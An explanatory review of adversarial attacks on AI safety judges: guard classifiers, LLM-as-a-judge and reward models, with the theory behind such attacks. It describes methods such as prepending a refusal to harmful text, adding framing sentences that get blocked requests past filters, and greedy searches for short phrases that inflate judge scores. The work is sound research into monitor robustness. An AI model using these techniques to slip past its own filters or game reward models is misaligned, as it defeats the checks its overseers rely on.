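# Adversarial attacks on learned safety classifiers and judges of model outputs

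## What is a learned safety judge, and what does it mean to fool one?

A learned safety judge is a trained model that decides whether a text, an action or a plan is acceptable. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text) use these judges to check what goes into the model and what comes out, and to help train it, because human reviewers could not read it all. An adversarial attack on a safety judge is a deliberate search for inputs that make it return the wrong verdict. Researchers have studied adversarial attacks on trained models for more than a decade, at first mostly on programs that recognise objects in photographs.

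### Guard models, LLM judges and reward models

A guard model is a classifier trained to flag harmful inputs or outputs. A typical example is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a general language model with seven billion parameters that was trained further on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model takes in a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and a description of the output format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the categories that the text violates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of "unsafe" as the first word of the answer serves as a score between 0 and 1.

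Whoever runs the judge then sets one or more thresholds that turn the score into a decision. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same policy to all the judges they compared on input moderation, sending a message to human review at a harm probability of 0.35 and blocking it at 0.70. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that returns a verdict, the main category of harm and its confidence in that category, so that an operator can block high-confidence cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person or a larger classifier.

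The choice of cut-off can greatly change a guard model's measured accuracy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes guard models with a third label, "controversial", which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode as safe. On ToxicChat, a public test set of user prompts, the largest of these guards had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct; 100 is perfect.) On another test set, Aegis, the same model did better in strict mode, scoring 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The order reversed because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe. A guard's accuracy figure therefore depends on the labellers' policy as well as on the model and the cut-off.

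An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or classify a text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of texts to judge, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), and R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a preference. The judgment is absolute when X contains one text, a comparison when it contains two, and usually a ranking when it contains more. Changing the policy only takes a new prompt, but LLM judges are slow. The five that Li and colleagues tested needed a median of 4 to 24 seconds per decision. The same study covers Jev, a commercial product that doesn't fit neatly into either class. It generates no text, takes a list of questions that the developer fixed in advance, and returns a probability for each possible answer in about 0.7 seconds.

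Reward models give an answer a numerical score, which serves as the target when developers train another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard form: the reward model takes in a prompt and a response, puts out a single number r, and learns from pairs of responses of which a human preferred one. The usual training objective, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it, comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. That model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

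σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training adjusts r until the human choices become as probable as possible. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. A reward model therefore has no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable.

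These kinds overlap. *RLBFF* (2025) trains reward models to answer Yes or No to whether a response satisfies a stated principle, and uses log p(Yes) − log p(No) as the reward, which is similar to how Llama Guard's score is computed. One version generates written reasoning before it answers, as many LLM judges do, which makes it roughly a hundred times slower.

### Four uses and two errors

Judges filter a model's inputs and outputs, grade models in evaluations, and supply the reward in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of filter for Anthropic's Claude models. Their input filter reads the whole request. Their output filter estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold. To test the filters, they used another judge that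 compared answers with a list of the technical points a harmful answer would contain. One judge can also have several uses. The Qwen Team used its guard model both to filter text as it streamed out and to provide feedback for training another model. When a guard is used this way, any blind spot it has affects both the filter and the training feedback.

A judge can pass something harmful (a miss) or flag something harmless (a false alarm). Both errors occur even without an attacker. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, the six judges that Li and colleagues ran on the full moderation task missed 11–21% of the harmful requests and flagged 9–27% of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

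An attacker nearly always wants a filter to miss harmful content. False alarms are mostly the operator's problem, and operators watch them closely. Sharma and colleagues report that their later classifiers raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which they present as low enough for deployment. But an attacker who wants to disable a filter could cause false alarms on purpose. When Li and colleagues added one reassuring sentence to harmless requests, the share that three GLM-family judges declined to pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%, enough to fill a human review queue with harmless requests.

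When a judge is used for grading, a developer who wants a model to look safe benefits if the judge misses harmful answers, while someone who has published a new attack benefits if it counts refusals as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges make the second kind of error even when nobody is cheating, which inflates reported attack success.

When a judge's score is used as the reward in training, the damaging error is a high score for a bad answer. Training can find any such answers without an outside attacker, because it keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score.

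### When the judge is wrong, and when the question has changed

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a broad definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research on images used a narrower definition, in which the attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels so slightly that a person typically cannot tell the two pictures apart. The narrower definition is convenient because such a small change guarantees that the true label stays the same, so nobody has to check that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

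Text offers no such guarantee. As Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, any two different sentences can be told apart, and a single word can reverse a meaning. They examined two well-known attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier of film reviews changes its verdict. In one case the attack turned "riveting" into "baffling" and "romantic ride" into "sappy motorbike", and the verdict went from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake. Human raters scored how well the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had set. When they tightened the rules of one attack until its output met human standards of meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. So most of the apparent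 weakness of those classifiers had come from loose standards for what counts as the same text.

An automatic check also cannot settle whether a changed text is close enough to the original. Many attacks accept a change only if a second model rates the two texts as similar enough, but *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that adversarial inputs can fool this second model too.

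For a safety judge, an adversarial example is an input, found by search, that the judge misclassifies even though a careful human's verdict would be clear. The text doesn't have to look natural. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who crops and distorts a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright detector. Viewers can see the distortion but don't mind it. Similarly, an attacker can garble a request to get it past a filter, as long as the model behind the filter can still understand it. These attacks are token-level, since the change is noise to a human reader. Meaning-level attacks work through what the added text says, and are difficult for a human to judge.

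In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 model replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, and added fixed passages before or after them without changing the replies themselves. Some passages changed only the tone, for instance by moralising, while others added a claim, such as a false educational context. The harmful replies still contained their instructions in full, so a judge that changed its verdict on one of them to "safe" made an error. Zhou and colleagues report the two kinds of passage separately because an added claim could arguably justify a different verdict, but that objection seems weak when the harm lies in the reply itself.

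Requests are different because their harm depends on what the assistant would do with them. Li and colleagues' strongest attack on input moderation kept the harmful request and added one sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model used as the judge, then passed 56% of the messages it had previously blocked. Li and colleagues do not claim that these were mistakes. An answer that explained motives without giving a method would do little harm, so the judge may have correctly assessed what the message now asked for. Whether it did depends on what the assistant would have written, which the experiment did not record.

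### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the judge's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how each change to the input would change the score. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. The makers of a guard model often decide which kind of access attackers will have when they publish it. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists the Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma models among those with open weights, so anyone has white-box access to them. Commercial moderation services can be used only through an interface, which limits attackers to black-box access.

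Attackers can also have intermediate levels of access, and Li and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, the attacker sees only whether a message got through. In the second, the attacker also knows the questions put to the judge, which is realistic for Jev because its vendor publishes a recommended list. In the third, the attacker buys access and experiments offline. This is cheap, as a complete search over 50 requests against Jev cost about five cents.

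An attacker without access to the target's weights can also develop the attack on a surrogate, a different model that is easier to study, and then try it on the target. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a judge that was not used to develop it. Transfer matters most for a universal attack, one fixed change that works on many different inputs, because a single search on one surrogate could then produce an attack that works with many messages and against many judges.

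It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a new model on them. In an adaptive attack, the defender commits first, and the attacker designs the attack around the known defence. Stopping older attacks is therefore an easier test for a defence than stopping adaptive ones. Several published methods for detecting adversarial images failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

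### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the judge gives the verdict the attacker wanted. It is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts were counted. In a hypothetical example, a guard model receives 100 harmful messages and flags 80 of them when there is no attack. An attacker then adds a phrase to every message, and 20 of those 80 now pass. Li and colleagues calculate the ASR over only the cases that were correctly flagged before the attack, which here gives 20/80, or 25%. But the guard had already missed 20 messages without the attack, and if those still pass, 40 of the 100 harmful messages now get through.

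Both numbers are correct. The 25% is the share of the guard's correct flags that the attack reverses, and the 40% is the share of harmful messages that get past the guard under attack. The two measures can rank judges in opposite orders. Suppose a second invented guard flags 50 of the 100 harmful messages when there is no attack and misses 5 of those 50 under attack. Its ASR is 10%, lower than the first guard's 25%, but it lets 55 harmful messages through, compared with the first guard's 40.

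An ASR also needs a stated definition of success. In the test that added a sentence about motives, Jev flagged 79 harmful requests before the sentence was added. Afterward, 7 of them passed outright, an ASR of 9%, and another 12 dropped from "block" to "review". Counting those 12 as successes too would raise the ASR to 24%.

Many judges do not always return the same verdict on the same text, so some of an attack's apparent successes may be noise. The clean flip rate is how often the verdict changes when an unattacked input is sent again. Suppose the first invented guard has a clean flip rate of 5%. About 4 of its 80 flagged messages would have passed if resent unchanged, so the attack accounts for perhaps 16 of the 20 successes, or 20% instead of 25%. This subtraction is rough because the flip rate covers changes in both directions. If the attack's ASR had been only 5%, 4 messages would have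 passed, about as many as with resending alone, and there would be no evidence that the added phrase had any effect. The sample of 80 is also small enough that chance in the choice of messages alone leaves the 25% uncertain by nearly ten percentage points either way.

Clean flip rates vary enough between judges to affect how an ASR should be read. On input moderation, Li and colleagues measured a rate of 1.0% for Jev and between 4.8% and 8.6% for the five LLM judges. An ASR of 5% would therefore be evidence that an attack works on Jev, but not that it works on some of the LLM judges, which flip at least that often without an attack. Zhou and colleagues scored each unaltered reply three times and counted how often the three verdicts disagreed. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts disagreed on 4.8% of replies, while none of the added passages changed more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts, so they concluded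 only that it is a noisy judge.

GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, is a clearer case. When Zhou and colleagues placed a brief refusal before the unchanged harmful text, 58 of the judge's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts changed to "safe", an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.9%. Repeated scorings of unaltered replies disagreed only 0.5% of the time. Noise should also push some verdicts the other way, but only 2 moved from "safe" to "unsafe". Disagreement rose to 10.0% when they scored the altered texts three times, so a flip rate measured on clean inputs can understate the noise under attack. But a majority vote over those three scorings only lowered the ASR to 18.2%.

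## What does the theory built on image classifiers predict for judges of text?

A short search can often change a verdict that rarely changes when someone resends the same message. Researchers first found this contrast in image classifiers and have proposed three main explanations: how a model adds up its inputs, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the patterns a classifier learns from its training data. All three could be partly true, and they lead to somewhat different predictions for judges of text.

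### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε, so that no change cancels another. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then moves by

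ε × m × n.

This grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record is 1/255. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, changing each input by one step in the direction that raises the score shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. Both changes would be invisible, but the first moves the score 388 times as far. If the classifier uses the function σ to turn its score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of a class from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 from the same starting point changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

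Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, are usually designed to behave almost linearly over short distances because this makes them easier to train. To test this, they calculated the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel affects the network's training error. They then changed every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raised the error. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by a quarter of the pixel range raised one type of network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. People could still read the altered digits. Training the network with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the attack still produced error rates of 86% to 90%.

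The linear account also explains why attacks transfer, since models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. When this network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For this network and a much less linear type, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain every error that transfers between models.

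Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise a stronger objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They point out that some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly not linear, and that less linear classifiers have not been more robust. So attacks on a near-linear network take little computation, but making the network less linear doesn't remove the errors.

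### Errors close to almost every point

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied how far a typical input can be from the nearest error, without considering the classifier's weights. They built an artificial task in which every input is a point on one of two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points and then found no errors among 20 million new ones. A directed search still found misclassified points on the spheres, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

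In high dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator follows roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. If a classifier makes errors on 1% of this sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. A cap that covers 1% of the surface starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.023. Even then, a typical point lies only about 0.023 from an error, because it is near the equator, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

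In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share μ of a normal distribution above it. The formula contains nothing about the model. It also implies that accuracy buys little distance: reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, ten thousand times fewer errors, only doubles the distance from 0.023 to 0.048. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came out close to this limit.

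The spheres are an unusually convenient case, because each class covers its sphere evenly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replace this with a weaker assumption. They allow a class to be denser in some places than in others, up to a maximum of V times the density of an even spread, and consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. A random member of this class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

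1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, at most 2.3 × V in every million members of the class could be safe. If the class spreads evenly over half the sphere, V is 2, and practically every member is vulnerable. If the class fits into a millionth of the sphere, V is at least a million, so the limit is above 100% and the formula doesn't show that any member is vulnerable.

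Real images are much closer to the second case, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and most combinations of pixels look like static. Shafahi and colleagues show that the number of dimensions matters less than people had assumed. When they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, the number of dimensions grew, but they proved that the best achievable robustness stayed the same in proportion to the size of the picture. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 3,136 of one set of enlarged digits, but its classifiers were far easier to fool, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the photographs within each class.

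Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that geometry does not force real classifiers to be as fragile as they are. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. As far as this argument goes, a classifier of about the same accuracy could be five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

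Some versions of the argument need no assumption about how real images are distributed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the same geometry to random noise that a tester adds to a picture. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture with 150,528 inputs, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per input. The noise moves the picture a total distance of about 39, but half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ilyas and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the classifier errs under noise.

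More recent work supports a different geometric cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that several kinds of image network have adversarial examples even when their weights are random, so the cause can't lie only in what networks learn. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images that people would put in that class. This partly answers the objection that real images occupy only a tiny region, because the set a network assigns to a class extends far outside that region, in directions that ordinary tests don't cover.

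### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial vulnerability to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every input. Many features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier learns these fragile features along with the robust ones, and an attacker can then change an input so that the fragile features indicate the wrong label.

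They tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled. For each picture, they chose another class at random, changed the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier assigned the picture to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might therefore carry the label "frog". A new classifier trained only on these pictures identified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The same method reached 87.9% on a simplified, nine-class version of ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In a harder variant, a fixed rule determined the wrong label, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the simplified ImageNet, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes.

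They also did the reverse, building training pictures that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. A classifier trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was 85.4% accurate without an attack. Under a mild attack, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a standard classifier. So changing only the training data can make a classifier more robust.

On this account, attacks transfer because models trained on similar data rely on the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

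Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many of the changes that fool one network also fool another. For each test digit, they looked for directions, all at right angles to one another, in which a limited change would fool a network. They found about 44 directions on average for one simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. With two convolutional networks, the more usual type for images, they found 15 directions, and only 2 transferred from one network to the other.

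The same study also describes a case in which attacks do not transfer. Tramèr and colleagues added a two-pixel mark to pictures of the digits 3 and 7. A linear classifier could not use the mark, but a slightly more complex one could use it to tell the digits apart. Both classifiers were easy to fool, but attacks on either one failed against the other. For attacks to transfer, then, two models must rely on the same features as well as be vulnerable.

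Some adversarial examples do not fit the features account. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not transfer to other models, and a new classifier cannot learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Other papers question the nature of the features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a model should learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

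Two studies offer another explanation, superposition. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features share directions and interfere with one another. An attacker can then affect the feature that matters by slightly changing many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests this in toy models and a common image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In the toy setting of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the features no longer shared directions. That study also argues that correlations in the data lead separate networks to arrange their features in similar ways, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks even if the images contain no fragile pattern. Both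 results come largely from small models, so they show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but not what share it causes in practice.

### Five predictions

The accounts lead to five predictions about judges of text: adversarial inputs will be abundant, high accuracy will give little protection against them, a single attack will work across many inputs, attacks on one judge will transfer to others, and robust training will only partly succeed. No single account supports all five equally well, so evidence from text judges could confirm some predictions and refute others.

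Abundance means that a directed search finds an error near almost any input, although random changes of the same size rarely cause one. The linear account explains the difference between directed and random changes, a factor of 388 in the worked example, and concentration of measure (the crowding of points near the equator) explains why hardly any input would be safe. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundary between classes was much nearer in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which agrees with both explanations. Tests of text judges need to include random changes for comparison, because if random text did as well as a search, for example in raising a reward model's score, the judge would simply be unreliable.

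The theory predicts that high accuracy on ordinary tests protects a judge very little. The strongest support comes from concentration of measure, where making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubled the distance to the nearest one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that most such proofs assume a classifier that makes at least a few ordinary errors, but it also gives limits for a classifier that makes none. The features account adds that some of the accuracy comes from fragile features. If more accurate judges had consistently lower attack success rates, that would be evidence against this prediction.

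The linear account most directly predicts universality, meaning that one fixed change works on many inputs, because the best direction of attack depends on the model's weights and not on the picture. Tramèr and colleagues calculated the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then used it to shift every 3 towards the 7s and every 7 towards the 3s, without using any model. This reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The features account also predicts universality, since a pattern that signals "frog" should do so in most pictures. Concentration of measure does not predict it, because each input could have its own nearby error in a different direction.

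The theory predicts that attacks will transfer between judges that developers trained separately. This prediction rests on the judges having shared features, similar weights or similar interference. Concentration of measure again gives no support, since two judges could each err on 1% of inputs without sharing any errors. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks trained from different random starting points. An attack designed against all twelve gave an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack designed against just one still gave 87.9%. But the counterexample with the two-pixel mark and the adversarial bugs suggest that transfer should be incomplete, and that it should weaken as models come to rely on different features.

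Robust training, which means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels, should only partly protect a judge and should make it less accurate on unaltered text. When Ilyas and colleagues used robust training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from zero to 70.9%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. According to the features account, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell because the classifier had to give up useful patterns. This loss of accuracy is the least certain part of the five predictions. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, robust training reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on normal digits. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

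### Where text differs from images

A text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot change a token by 1/255 as they could a pixel value. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, which a reader may well notice. The linear account's 150,528 invisible changes therefore have no direct counterpart in text.

But a few large changes can also add up. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens to a message and chooses each from a vocabulary of 128,000, a realistic size for a current language model. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the tokens' effects on the judge's score add up and follow a normal distribution. The best token would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, so 20 well-chosen tokens would move the score by about 88 standard deviations. Twenty random tokens would typically move it by √20, or about 4.5. The search would be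 about 20 times as effective as chance, which is well below the factor of 388 for the picture but still a large advantage. In a real judge, a token's effect depends on the words around it, so the true factor could be quite different.

Adversarial strings can also be abundant simply because there are so many possible strings. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², possible strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁹⁰ of them made the judge err on a given message, about 10¹² such strings would still exist. An attacker who tried a billion random strings would almost certainly find none of them, so they matter only if something guides the search, such as the gradient (with white-box access) or the judge's scores.

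There is some evidence that discrete inputs do not protect a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. They changed fewer than 10 features on average, again using only the difference between the averages of the two classes. This reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network.

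*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measured how much of the input an attacker has to control to dictate what a language model predicts next. Across models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a hundred, controlling each bit of output required controlling between 16 and 25 bits of input, and the rate was similar whether the attacker changed tokens or the model's internal activations. A free choice among 128,000 tokens is worth 17 bits, and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is one bit, so at this rate one or two tokens would be enough to determine a verdict. This is a rough extrapolation, because the experiments did not involve safety judges. The similar rates for tokens and activations suggest that an attacker who can change only tokens has fewer bits to control, but that each bit is about as effective.

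The lack of a natural distance between texts is a bigger problem for the theory. One can count the changed tokens instead, and Shafahi and colleagues have a theorem about a similar case, attacks that change only a few pixels by any amount. It applies to text if one divides each pixel's range into 128,000 equal slices and lets each slice stand for a token. But even if the attacker may replace every token, the theorem guarantees errors only for a class of texts in which about 47,000 different tokens (128,000 divided by e ≈ 2.718) are equally likely at every position. Real sentences are far less varied, so the theorem guarantees nothing about ordinary messages. This makes concentration of measure the weakest of the three accounts for text.

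The number of changed tokens also doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Swapping a few words can reverse the correct verdict, as in the altered film reviews, while appending a long string of nonsense may not. For safety judges, a "nearby" error therefore has to mean one that an attacker can reach by a short edit or addition that leaves a careful human's verdict unchanged.

The features account does not depend on distance in the same way, and in text a fragile feature can be something anyone can read. In ordinary data, a reply that opens with a refusal is probably harmless, so the opening is a useful feature, but it is fragile because an attacker can put a refusal in front of any text. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a brief refusal before unchanged harmful text reversed a fifth of the correct "unsafe" verdicts, as this account would predict. They did not trace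 the error to the training data, though, so it may have a different cause.

Finally, safety judges are less independent than the image classifiers in the transfer experiments. Researchers usually trained each of those classifiers from scratch, whereas developers of safety judges usually start from an existing language model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, and several judges may share the same base. Two such judges could have inherited the same adversarial bugs, which should not transfer at all in the image setting. Even judges with different bases have probably learned from much of the same public text. A high rate of transfer between two judges is therefore weak evidence for shared fragile features unless their bases differ. Comparing pairs of judges that share a base with pairs that don't would be more informative. If attacks transfer only between judges with the same base, inherited weights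 are the likelier cause.

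## Can a short added phrase make a language-model judge approve anything?

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that push a text model towards one chosen answer when added to any input. On SNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, these triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. Triggers developed with white-box access to one model also worked on others.

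Those models had each learned a narrow task from labelled examples, whereas an LLM judge gets its task from a prompt. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) describe *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* as the first study of whether a universal phrase can also fool an LLM judge.

### A phrase that raises almost every score

Their judge takes in a text and rates it from 1 to 5. Since it assigns a probability P(k) to each rating k, Raina and colleagues could calculate an expected score,

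ŝ = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

A judge that gives a 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5 has an expected score of 4.4. This score changes slightly when the probabilities do, even if the most likely rating stays the same, so an attacker can use it to see which of two unsuccessful phrases came closer to working.

A cheat wants a better rank among competing texts, but calculating ranks for every trial phrase takes a lot of computation. Raina and colleagues instead looked for the phrase with the highest average expected score over a set of training texts. Their greedy search tries every word in an English word list as the first word of the phrase, keeps the one with the highest average, and then does the same for each later word. With a list of, say, 100,000 words, finding a four-word phrase this way takes 400,000 trials, while trying every possible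 four-word phrase would take 10²⁰. However, a greedy search can miss words that only work in combination.

Raina and colleagues ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a small language model with three billion parameters, using two public datasets. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The search used only 40 summaries from SummEval and 24 replies from TopicalChat, and they tested the phrases on articles and conversations not used in the search. They also attacked the same model as a comparing judge, which gives the probability that the first of two texts is better. It judges each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for a position. The table gives the results for phrases of four words, or about five tokens.

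| What the judge assessed | Score from 1 to 5, before → after | Chance of winning a comparison, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency with the article | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

On overall quality, adding the attack phrase improved a summary's average rank from 8.5 to 1.03 out of 16, so it came first nearly every time. A two-word phrase was enough to reach an average rank of 1.18.

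The phrases that worked on single scores are mostly rare words of praise. A human reader would find them odd but not random, so they fall between token-level and meaning-level attacks. No careful marker would raise a grade because of them. A check for improbable wording catches many of them.

FlanT5-xl was a poor judge of summaries even without an attack. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with those of human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But other models were also vulnerable to added phrases. Searching for phrases directly on Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, worked at least as well, and the phrases found on FlanT5-xl raised some scores on other judges.

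### Why comparing two texts is harder to attack

The gap between the two columns could simply reflect more accurate judging, since FlanT5-xl agreed more with human raters when it compared summaries than when it scored them. The continuity of replies is a fairer test because the two methods agreed with human raters about equally well there, with correlations of 0.432 for scoring and 0.435 for comparing. The attack still added 1.3 points to the score but only four percentage points to the chance of winning a comparison.

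Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase attacking a single score only has to move the text into some region of unusual inputs where the judge happens to give high marks, while a phrase attacking a comparison has to work no matter which text the judge compares it with. They also tested a more specific explanation. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so the phrase has to raise the probability of the answer "first" when the attacked text comes first and lower it when that text comes second. When they always put the attacked text first and searched again, one added word raised that text's chance of winning from 42% to 50%, and longer phrases did no better. That is only slightly more than the attack achieved with both orders, so using both orders accounts for little of the protection.

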